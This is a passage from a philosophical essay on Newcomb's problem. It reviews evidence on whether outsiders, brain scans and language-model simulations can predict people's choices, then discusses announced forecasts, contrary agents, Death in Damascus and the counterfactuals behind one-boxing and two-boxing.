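The premise about self-awareness may be less demanding than it sounds. Huttegger cites Stalnaker's point that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs, so an agent may have the access it needs without being able to put it into words. This helps only with knowledge of motives, and a predictor may still know more than the agent about what people with those motives tend to do. Hoang gives the example of a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to many generations of students. Suppose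 that a new student tells him everything about her beliefs and desires, so that he knows her motives as well as she does. From past classes he knows whether students like her one-box 20% or 80% of the time, while she considers the two rates equally likely, so her p is 50% and her σ is 30 points. If he fills the box by Hoang's rule, she has a 68% chance of finding the million if she one-boxes and a 32% chance if she two-boxes, because her own choice is evidence about which kind of student she is.

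## Evidence on who predicts a choice better

Hoang's philosopher can predict his student's choice better than she can because he has watched many people like her choose. Researchers have tested whether outsiders have this kind of advantage, but their results support claims of different strength. In some studies, an outsider's forecast was more accurate than the person's own. In others, a predictor matched a person's answers almost as well as the person did when asked the same questions again. The weakest results show only that a predictor did better than chance, which it could do even if the person knew exactly what she would choose.

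### Forecasting oneself and forecasting one's peers

People tend to think that they are kinder than others. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, wanted to know whether this comes from overrating themselves or underrating everyone else. They asked people to forecast what they and their peers would do when they had a chance to be generous, and compared the forecasts with what people did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports the results together with those of a study of students who could vote in a US presidential election:

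| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |

People's forecasts of their own behavior were 23 to 40 points too high, while their forecasts for peers were only 3 to 13 points too high. Outsiders' forecasts were therefore more accurate than people's own, at least about how the group as a whole would behave.

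Newcomb's predictor also has to distinguish between individuals. A student's forecast that 56% of her peers will buy a daffodil doesn't identify which ones will. The voting study comes closer to testing this ability, because each peer read a few facts about one student, such as how interested she was in the election, and predicted what she would do. Dunning reports that in one of the voting studies, the forecasts of peers who had five such facts correlated 0.48 with whether the person voted, while people's forecasts of their own voting correlated 0.51. (A correlation of zero would mean that the forecasts didn't separate voters from non-voters at all, and one would mean that they did so perfectly.) By this measure, the peers predicted about as well as the people themselves, but no better.

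Even a forecast no better than the person's own might improve predictions when combined with it. In a linear regression, the peer's forecast would add nothing only if it correlated with the person's forecast at about 0.48 / 0.51 ≈ 0.94, which seems unlikely when the peer has read just five facts. But those facts came from the person herself, so if the peer's forecast did add something, the peer made better use of information the person already had.

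Helzer and Dunning, in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, attribute the difference to what each side focuses on. When students predicted their own exam results, they gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for. Their peers relied more on the students' past results, which made them less overoptimistic.

People also leave their circumstances out when they predict their own behavior. Emily Balcetis and Dunning described a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces and asked students who would help pick them up. The students said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other students to help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students had greatly overestimated other people as well as themselves, but they had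 correctly predicted that others would be much less likely to help in a group.

The bias is not universal. On Mallorca, children from Spain gave away about as many sweets as they had forecast, while children from Britain gave away far fewer. Dunning also thinks that people know more than outsiders do about their private doubts and anxieties. But people can often forecast their own conduct better by asking what they would expect of someone else in their position.

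People also think they are harder to predict than others are. In four experiments reported in *People believe they have more free will than others*, Pronin and Kugler (2010) had participants compare themselves with their peers. In the first, participants considered their own pasts and futures less predictable in advance. In the second and third, they saw more possible paths, good and bad, in their own futures. In the fourth, they thought intentions and desires played a larger part in their own future behavior.

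Pronin and Kugler measured beliefs about predictability, not how well anyone could predict the participants. Some people could be right to believe they are less predictable than most people, but a majority can't be. A player in Newcomb's problem who relies on this belief will probably underestimate the predictor.

### Forecasts from brain activity

In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a dot moving around a clock face and noted where it was when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, which began about half a second before the movement. By their own reports, the participants felt the urge only about a fifth of a second before moving.

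Libet didn't forecast any movements. He averaged recordings from dozens of them, working backwards from the moment each one happened. This method can't show how often the same build-up occurs without a movement following, so it doesn't even establish that an observer could predict movements better than chance. Many readers nevertheless took his result to mean that the brain decides before the person does.

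In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to try to predict people's choices. Fourteen people lay in a scanner and pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they felt the urge. The researchers trained a pattern-recognition program on some of the scans and used it to identify the button from others. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the predictive brain activity came about seven seconds before the participants said they had decided, or up to ten seconds if we allow for the scanner's delay.

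The program's 60% accuracy was better than chance and above the 50.05% needed for EDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But the study doesn't show that the program predicted choices better than the participants could, because they had no forecasts of their own. The researchers had asked them to act spontaneously and not to plan ahead.

Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a similar program could predict about as well from a person's previous button presses alone, without brain scans. People who try to be spontaneous don't produce truly random sequences, so the scans may partly have reflected the last choice rather than the beginnings of the next one.

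In the same year, Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. They proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that a person with no reason to move at any particular time moves when the activity crosses a threshold. Averaging the recordings backwards from each movement would then produce a smooth build-up, even though nothing had settled the movement when the build-up began.

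These experiments also used choices that didn't matter to the people making them. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) had people choose between charities. The usual readiness potential appeared when both charities would get the same amount whichever button the person pressed, but it was largely absent when the choice determined which charity would benefit. So the evidence from brain activity is weakest for choices people make for reasons, such as a player's choice between one box and two.

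### Simulating a particular person

A predictor could instead learn about someone's character by talking to her. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an automated interviewer to talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a large language model and prompted it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model's answers matched the participants' 68.85% of the time.

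People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers had the participants take the survey again two weeks later. They repeated 81.25% of their answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get what they call normalized accuracy:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

The model therefore predicted the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the 85% is not a raw rate of agreement and that the study covers questionnaires and short tasks, not how a person behaves over time.

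In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study to use a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The revision includes a baseline that predicts everyone will give the most common answer to each question.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
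| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model trained on participants' responses | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Guessing the most common answer, with no information about the individual, already scores 75% on the normalized measure, so a score of 85% or 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The interview and survey answers close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, but none of the predictors quite matches that consistency.

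Even a normalized accuracy of 100% would not mean that the model could predict a person's answers as well as she could. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, at random. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A predictor that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be 0.8/0.68, or about 118%. She could do equally well by forecasting "yes" herself. Park and colleagues measured whether people repeated their answers, not whether they could predict them, so the comparison can't show that the model predicted a person's answers better than she could.

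Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put such simulations through a harder test. They started from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of some 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions, which researchers had used to simulate those people. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the simulations were about 72% accurate, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. Peng and colleagues brought many of the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the prediction is off by one step out of six and scores 83%.

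| Information about the person | Average closeness | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to the earlier questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person made its predictions barely more accurate than giving it no information, and no more accurate than giving it demographic facts, within the margin of error. The correlation between predicted and actual answers improved more. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one given more information might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one for each person, but only the second model's predictions show which person feels less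 in control.

Even a correlation as weak as 0.20 could be enough for Newcomb's predictor. If choices and forecasts are both split evenly between yes and no, a predictor with that correlation is right 60% of the time. People's forecasts of their own voting had a much stronger correlation with what they did, 0.51, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

Park and colleagues' revised results are better on this point. Their best-informed simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation only 64% of the time, so they had captured something specific to that person. However, the two teams used different models and questions. Park and colleagues also tested familiar survey items, and they estimate that people state the answer to about one item in ten during the two-hour interviews and give some basis for inferring it for another four in ten.

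The advantage disappeared when the participants played for money. They played five games, including a prisoner's dilemma and one in which a player divides a sum with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors were:

- 0.39 for random guesses
- 0.28 for predicting the group's average choice for everyone
- 0.27 to 0.29 for the simulations, whatever they had to go on
- 0.21 for participants' own choices two weeks later.

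The interviews and surveys didn't help, partly because the simulated players chose too much like people maximizing their earnings. The specially trained model reduced its error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone, much like the predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone.

So a model that is good at predicting survey answers may be poor at predicting choices. Epley and Dunning's results suggest one reason. If 84% of people say they would cooperate and 61% do, a model that perfectly reproduced each person's answer would overestimate the group's cooperation by the same 23 percentage points as their own predictions. The stakes in the games were also small, and nobody had days to think. Someone deciding whether to leave $1,000 behind for a chance at $1 million may think of arguments that never came up in her interview, and none of these studies tested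 whether a model could predict how those arguments would affect her choice.

### Language models predicting themselves

With language models, researchers can give the agent and the outsider the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained the model Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of facts about its own answers, such as what the second character would be, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, against 31.8% for GPT-4o. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, against 36.6% for Llama. But the agent's advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models couldn't predict features of their longer answers, such as the name of a story's main character, better than by guessing the most common one. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting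 whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it, at 76.5% against 74.5%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation for this kind of advantage, that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and each model resembles itself most. When *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller models, predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, the outsider did as well as the model itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models judge whether a sentence was written at a high or low "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they did no better with their own sentences than with those of other models.

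## When the prediction is announced or used against the agent

Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast secret until the agent has chosen. If it revealed the forecast earlier, the agent could take it into account, and an agent determined to prove the predictor wrong could do so by choosing differently. A predictor can also use the agent's expectations about its own choice to the agent's disadvantage.

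### The Prediction Machine

The philosopher Amanda Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that forecasts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One subject, Bob, is a contrary agent, who does the opposite of whatever anyone tells him he will do. He does an act if its forecast probability is below 50%, and otherwise doesn't. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob too, as long as he hasn't seen its output. The researchers ask it what Bob will do once they have shown him its answer.

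Whatever the machine answers, Bob will try to make it wrong. Askell traces the problem to three assumptions:

- **Prediction:** some process accurately forecasts the outcome of every process.
- **Rebellion:** some process, when given a forecast of its own behavior, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** the two can run together, with the forecast from one going into the other.

If all three were true, Bob's act would have to both match the forecast and differ from it. The machine's 99% record is consistent with this, because it comes from people who hadn't seen their forecasts. The conflict arises only if we assume that enough information would make every choice predictable in every situation.

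If we give up Rebellion, Bob can't act against the machine's prediction after seeing it. People usually accept a similar limit on time travel, where a traveler can't kill his own grandfather before his parent's conception. But it is hard to believe that Bob loses control of himself whenever he sees a prediction. Askell finds the idea more defensible if Bob is predicting himself, since he might be unable to avoid forming an accurate forecast after deciding but before acting. If we give up Co-implementation, something will always go wrong when the researchers try the experiment, perhaps because the machine breaks down, and we have no independent reason to expect that.

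Prediction is the easiest to give up. Computer scientists already accept a similar limit, since no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Askell concludes that we may not always be able to predict what a free agent will do, even if the agent doesn't choose at random and we have full information about it. She doubts that this should worry us much, because the failures occur where the forecast influences the choice. The researchers also lose very little, since they still know that Bob will refrain if they tell him he will act, and that he will act if they tell him he won't. They just can't give him a prediction that will come true.

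Askell also uses Bob to question Joyce's claim that it is always a fallacy to reason from how likely one is to do something to whether one should do it. If Bob enjoys proving forecasts wrong, a forecast changes what he gets out of each act, so it can give him a good reason to choose one act over another.

### Whether the chooser has to accept a forecast

The brain scientist Donald MacKay had raised the problem of announced forecasts decades earlier. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he considers someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. If her brain is deterministic, an observer who knows everything about it and whatever might influence it could silently forecast her choice. But if he shows her the forecast, reading it changes the brain state he based it on. If he adjusts the forecast to allow for this, he must also allow for the effect of the adjustment,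 and so on without end. MacKay used this to distinguish voluntary acts from involuntary ones such as sneezes, which an observer could announce in advance without invalidating the forecast.

The regress is less of an obstacle than MacKay thought. The observer can work out how she would react to each possible message and then look for one that would come true:

| Type of chooser | If told "porridge" | If told "prunes" | Messages that come true |
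|---|---|---|---|
| Set on porridge | Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
| Set on prunes | Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
| Suggestible | Porridge | Prunes | Both |
| Contrary | Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

Only a contrary chooser, who does the opposite of whatever is announced, makes a correct announcement impossible. In other papers, MacKay developed a better argument, that choosers are never obliged to believe a forecast of their own choice. Suppose that a woman will eat porridge if she believes the forecast "porridge" and prunes if she doesn't. She will be right whether she believes the forecast or rejects it, so the observer can't accuse her of ignoring a fact that was settled regardless of what she believed.

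MacKay's argument works only when the agent's choice depends on whether she believes the forecast. If she would eat porridge either way, she would be mistaken to reject the forecast. Hieronymi's adopter may be in this position, since she could reach the same decision about the child even if she doubted her friend's forecast. So MacKay's claim is true of some voluntary choices but not all.

### Forecasts that the agent can work out for itself

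MacKay's observer and Askell's machine could both avoid failure by keeping quiet. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that sometimes even a secret forecast must fail. He imagined a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she ends up with. She also has all the information that the predictor uses and enough time to calculate what follows from it. The argument is a short proof by contradiction:

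1. Suppose that the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take option A, and that she will.
2. She has the same information, so she can work out that the predictor expects A.
3. She wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, so she takes something else.
4. So she doesn't take A, which contradicts the first step.

The predictor's information therefore either implies something false or implies no forecast. Scriven did not think this refuted determinism. He held that something causes the chooser's decision and that we could explain it afterwards, but he denied that determinism guarantees a forecast.

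The chooser can't prove every predictor wrong. If she has only two options and defies one predictor, a second predictor who expects her to do so will be right. Scriven accepted that with n options, she can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson identify a larger gap in Scriven's argument. They point out that the predictor's failure matters only if the predictor had enough computing power to finish its forecast, and that the chooser must also have enough to repeat the predictor's calculation. Scriven assumed that both could be true at once, which they call the Compatibility Premise.

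Suppose the chooser can calculate for one hour, and a predictor with three hours can work through everything she might do in that time. The predictor will forecast her choice correctly, because she can't repeat its three-hour calculation in one hour. If she has four hours, she can repeat it and do the opposite, but three hours are then too few to predict her. The predictor would need more time, and if it had enough, she would again be unable to repeat its calculation.

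Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a chooser who escapes it, but not that there could be a chooser who escapes every predictor. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but none is the largest. A chooser who could escape every predictor would need unlimited computing power. If the predictor could be unlimited too, each would have to wait for the other to finish, and neither ever would. Their reply succeeds because Scriven gave no reason to think both could finish. A secret forecast of a contrary agent is therefore possible in principle, if the predictor has enough of a lead.

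### Devices built to defy prediction

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) avoids this race by requiring the predictor to reveal its forecast. She describes a box with a red light and a green light that flashes red if someone enters the forecast "green" and green if someone enters "red". A few lines of ordinary computer code could control the lights this way, so determinism doesn't rule the box out. But determinism also seems to allow the being Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle and can calculate the whole future. If that being has to enter its forecast of which light will flash, either the forecast will be wrong or the box won't work as designed.

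Ismael's solution has two parts. The first is that determinism means the *complete* state of the world fixes what comes next, and nobody inside the world can know that state. In special relativity, for example, nothing travels faster than light, so nobody here can yet have detected an event happening now half a light-minute away, even though it may affect what happens here in a minute. The second is that the forecast interferes with the outcome. It is one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor must know what it is going to predict before it can predict the light. A bystander who hears the forecast can say at once which light will flash.

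Interference seems to be the main reason the prediction fails. Even if the box and the predictor are in a laboratory that no outside signal can enter, and the predictor knows everything about the box, the predictor still can't announce the right light.

### Freedom, or a limit on what can be announced

In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), Ismael treats a person's ability to defy any revealed forecast as a kind of freedom compatible with determinism. In her later paper, she says that determinism seemed threatening because it seemed to take this ability away, so the ability has a good claim to be the sense in which we are free. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for determinism or for whether deterministic systems are predictable. Izolda Takács, by contrast, argues that an omniscient predictor can't exist and that scientific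 determinism contradicts itself.

Takács's conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A predictor can forecast Bob's choice without contradiction if it seals the forecast in an envelope and Bob can't work out what is inside. Defiance also isn't enough for freedom, since the box with two lights defies every forecast and is not free in any interesting sense. Freedom doesn't require defiance either, because a kind woman who hears that she will help a stranger may help anyway, and she is no less free than Bob.

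Still, the ability to defy a forecast distinguishes Bob, whose behavior depends on what he hears, from the compulsive two-boxer, who grabs the transparent box whatever anyone predicts. MacKay said that a silent observer takes away the chooser's opportunity to prove the forecast wrong but not her power to do so. This supports the claim that she has the ability to choose otherwise. It doesn't show that the alternative was physically possible, because a person who has heard a forecast has a slightly different past from one who hasn't. An incompatibilist can accept that Bob would have defied an announced forecast and still deny that he could have done anything else when none was announced.

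### When an announcement can be right

Social scientists worried about announced forecasts because people react to published predictions of prices and votes. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and, separately, Herbert Simon showed that a forecaster can sometimes publish a prediction that is still exactly right after people react to it.

Let p be the announced probability that someone will act, and let f(p) be the probability that she acts after hearing it. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Suppose that she is mildly contrary and f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p:

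| Announced probability | Probability that she then acts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 100% | 20% |

Solving p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives 1.6p = 0.8, so p = 0.5. The forecaster should announce 50%.

In this case, even MacKay's endless chain of allowances leads to the right answer, 50%. If the forecaster starts with 80%, allowing for the agent's reaction gives 32%, and allowing for her reaction to that gives 60.8%. The next figures are 43.5% and 53.9%. Each figure is 60% as far from 50% as the one before.

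A correct announcement exists if f has no jumps. At p = 0 the response can't be below the announcement, and at p = 1 it can't be above it, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

Bob's response does jump when the announced probability p reaches 0.5. He is certain to act if p is below 0.5 and certain to refrain otherwise, so f(p) is always one or zero. Only an announcement of one or zero could therefore be correct, but he refrains if one is announced and acts if zero is announced. Every announcement is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

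Scriven pointed out that elections can jump in the same way. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but a tenth of all voters would desert him if he looked likely to win. If a pollster forecasts that he will win, he gets 44%, and if the pollster forecasts anything else, he gets 54%, so every forecast is wrong. If only 3% of voters would desert him, the pollster could announce 51% and be right. The economist J. S. Jordan showed in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that the problem is not limited to such sudden reversals. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

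Even when a correct announcement exists, it may not be very informative. A forecast of 50% for the mildly contrary woman is correct because about half of the people like her would act after hearing it, but we can't tell from it whether she will.

### Predictors that use the agent's expectations

Some agents would like to defy a forecast but can't find out what it is. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* discusses the standard example, Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A traveler must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted her choice and is already waiting in the city he predicted. His predictions are extremely reliable, but her choice doesn't affect where he is.

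| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | She dies | She lives |
| She goes to Damascus | She lives | She dies |

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and treat Death as a perfect predictor. If her credence that she will go to Aleppo is a, then her credence that Death is in Aleppo is also a. CDT holds his location fixed, so

U(Aleppo) = 1 − a and U(Damascus) = a.

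If she is 70% sure that she will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.3 and Damascus 0.7, so CDT recommends Damascus. But once she is 70% sure that she will go to Damascus, the values swap and CDT recommends Aleppo. The values are equal only when she is 50% sure of each. EDT gives both cities a value of zero, because choosing either is conclusive evidence that Death is waiting there, so it doesn't recommend one over the other.

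Gallow thinks it is a defect in CDT that an act can stop being permissible just because the agent expects to do it. He also thinks CDT gets something right, because whichever city the traveler goes to, the other would have saved her. A friend who could see Death waiting in Aleppo would think it much better for her to go to Damascus, even if he knew she wouldn't. Her choice still affects whether she survives, even though she can't make herself confident of surviving. If she had a coin whose fall Death couldn't foresee, she could toss it to choose a city and have an even chance of living. Scriven gave similar advice to contrary agents who can't work out what a predictor expects.

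Death predicts the traveler's act, whereas Hoang proves a theorem about a predictor that needs to know only the agent's option-credences, the probabilities the agent gives to its own choices. There are n boxes and one prize. The predictor has the same data and prior as the agent's belief-forming part, so it can calculate those credences. It then puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box that the agent gives itself at most a 1/n chance of choosing. Such a box must exist, because n probabilities all above 1/n would add up to more than one.

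With two boxes, the prize goes in Box 1 if the agent thinks it at most 50% likely that it will choose Box 1, and in Box 2 otherwise:

| Credence in choosing Box 1 | Where the prize is | Credence in missing the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Box 1 | 80% |
| 50% | Box 1 | 50% |
| 51% | Box 2 | 51% |
| 90% | Box 2 | 90% |

The agent knows the rule and its own credences, so it knows where the prize is. Yet it must consider itself at least 50% likely to choose the wrong box, or at least 90% likely if there are ten boxes. EDT and CDT agree about which box is best, so the problem doesn't come from their dispute.

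It seems that the agent should take the box with the prize, but its belief-forming part cannot consistently expect it to. If it did, its credences would have to follow Bob's rule. It would have to be certain that the agent will choose Box 1 if its credence in Box 1 is at most 50%, and certain that the agent won't if that credence is higher. No credence satisfies this rule, for the same reason that no announcement to Bob is correct.

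Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee the best choice. The theorem limits what an agent can *expect* of itself. An agent that is 90% confident of choosing Box 1 might still choose Box 2 and win. A procedure that always did this would win every time, but the agent's beliefs about its own choices would be badly wrong. On the strong thesis of Levi and Spohn, a deliberating agent has no credences about which option it will choose, so the predictor would have none to use.

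Hoang notes that the theorem does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, because AIXI's rewards may depend on its actions but not on the probabilities it assigned to them. A real agent's rewards can depend on those probabilities too, since the agent is part of a world in which others can study it.

### Choosing with news from the future

A predictor works from evidence about the past. Gallow considers an oracle who perceives future events, as a time traveler might, and tells the agent about them. He calls the resulting knowledge foreknowledge, meaning knowledge that is at least partly about the future and that the future events cause. Foreknowledge may be impossible, but an agent could reasonably think it had some.

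In Gallow's simplest case, an agent can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle has told her that it will land tails. If CDT used the coin's 50% chance of heads, it would value the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25 and recommend taking it. He thinks this would be terrible advice. How the coin lands doesn't depend on whether she bets, so she should hold tails fixed, which makes the bet a certain loss of $50.

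Knowing what to do is harder when the predicted event depends on the agent's choice. Suppose she must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and if she flips it, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she neither wins nor loses money. The oracle says the coin she flips will land tails.

If she flips the black coin, she will lose $90. But if she flips the white one, the oracle's news was about the white coin, and flipping the black one instead would have been worth 2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30 on average. So if b is her credence that she will flip the black coin,

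U(black) = −$90 × b + $30 × (1 − b) = $30 − $120 × b.

CDT recommends the white coin if b is above 25% and the black one if it is below 25%, so this is another version of Death in Damascus. Most people feel that she should obviously choose the white coin, because they think the coin will land tails whatever she does. Gallow calls this a fatalistic illusion. She knows that the coin she flips will land tails, but not that the other coin would have landed tails if she had flipped it. An evidentialist can answer that everyone who trusts the oracle and flips the black coin loses $90, much as one-boxers point out that two-boxers leave with less money. Gallow also makes the more modest claim that such cases pose no *new* problem for CDT, which the parallel with Death in Damascus supports.

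The oracle may also predict the choice itself. Suppose the agent can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle says she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should take the $100, since the prediction changes neither what she wants nor what each option would give her. Even if she knew she would take the $1, that wouldn't excuse taking it, just as knowing that he will sleep through an important meeting doesn't excuse a man for staying in bed. As she reaches for the $100, she should become increasingly confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misheard. Like Bob, she defies the prediction, but only because $100 is better than $1.

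The philosopher Reuben Stern defends a theory that holds foreknowledge fixed when comparing options. In his example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells the agent that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she may as well enjoy the cigarettes. Gallow also assumes that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. The oracle's news is then mainly a sign that she will smoke, and if she does, the smoking will blacken her lungs. If she refuses, she has good reason to think the oracle was wrong.

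## Whether the prediction would have been different

Suppose an agent takes both boxes and finds only $1,000, because the predictor forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty. If the agent had taken only the opaque box, would it have found nothing or $1,000,000?

| | Forecast if the agent had one-boxed | What it would have found | What two-boxing did for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past stays the same | Two-boxing | $0 | Gained it $1,000 |
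| The prediction changes with the act | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Cost it $999,000 |

Both sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether the prediction would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. Nobody can check that counterfactual by looking in the box.

### Holding the past fixed

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, follow Stalnaker in comparing what would happen if the agent did each act. They interpret this "if" as holding fixed everything before the act. The two-boxer that found the box empty would therefore still have found it empty if it had left the $1,000 behind.

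Before choosing, the agent can consider two statements: "if I one-boxed, I would get a million" and "if I two-boxed, I would get only a thousand". *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that on Gibbard and Harper's reading, the statement about the act the agent won't do is false, even if the predictor always turns out to be right. The predictor would have been wrong if the agent had chosen differently, but its record stays perfect because the agent never does.

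David Lewis defended a similar reading, in line with his view that the distant past would have been the same even if a deterministic agent had acted differently. He knew that people sometimes reason backwards from a hypothetical act to a different past, but he thought this required a special context.

The best argument for holding the past fixed is that an agent chooses in order to make a difference, and it can make a difference only to what its act influences. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise the agent to take both boxes, whether that box was full or empty. Letting the past vary with the act also seems to justify pointless acts. A low barometer reading normally means low air pressure, so in a sense the pressure would be higher if the reading were higher, but that is no reason to push the needle up to prevent a storm.

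### Letting the prediction change with the act

A backtracking counterfactual lets the past differ to fit the supposed act. Such statements can sound natural. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows an example from Kent Bach about a man obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. He went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten.

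Terence Horgan used backtracking to defend one-boxing in 1981. He started from the fact that it is vague which possible worlds count as "nearest" to ours. To find the nearest world in which the agent one-boxes, we can keep the contents of the box the same, which makes the predictor wrong there, or keep the predictor's success the same, which makes the box full. Horgan argued that an agent in Newcomb's problem should keep the predictor's success the same, because the predictor will almost certainly turn out to have been right. A comparison that holds the contents fixed therefore gives a large role to a world that the agent is almost certain it won't end up in.

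Leslie adds a reason for thinking that the prediction would have been different. He imagines that the predictor runs a computer model of him that develops faster than he does, along with a model of the boxes. If he opens the transparent box, the model will already have opened its copy of that box, and the predictor will have left out the million. Leslie says that he "quasi-causes" the model's choice, meaning that he can guarantee it because the model is a replica of him, without causing it or sending anything back in time.

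To show that the missing causal link doesn't matter, Leslie replaces the replica with an actor who tries to copy whatever Leslie does. Each has two buttons, one worth a thousand minutes of freedom if both press it and the other worth a million. Pressing the thousand-minute button does slightly better whatever the actor presses, so it dominates. But this would be a terrible reason to press it, because the actor will almost certainly copy the choice. Leslie thinks the same holds for an equally reliable replica, and he would still press the million-minute button if their choices differed 8% of the time.

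A two-boxer can object that the actor waits to see what Leslie does, so everyone agrees that the actor would have pressed a different button if Leslie had. The replica made its choice earlier, and the two sides dispute whether that choice would have been different. Leslie's argument is strongest for a perfect replica, which can't choose differently from him unless something breaks down. It is weaker for a predictor that relies on a few facts about someone's character, because someone with those traits might have chosen otherwise.

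One-boxers also have an answer to the barometer. Pushing the needle breaks the link between the reading and the air pressure. An agent that one-boxes because of its ordinary reasoning doesn't break the link between its reasoning and the forecast. This helps with predictors that model how the agent thinks, but not with the smoking lesion, where nothing has modelled the smoker's reasoning. (Functional decision theory makes this difference central.)

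### Whether each side assumes its conclusion

We will want to hold the contents of the box fixed when comparing the agent's options if we already think the agent can't control them, but we will want to hold the predictor's success fixed if we already think the agent should trust the predictor under both options. Each side can therefore accuse the other of choosing the counterfactual that gives the answer it wants. By 1985 Horgan himself had come to see the debate as a stalemate.

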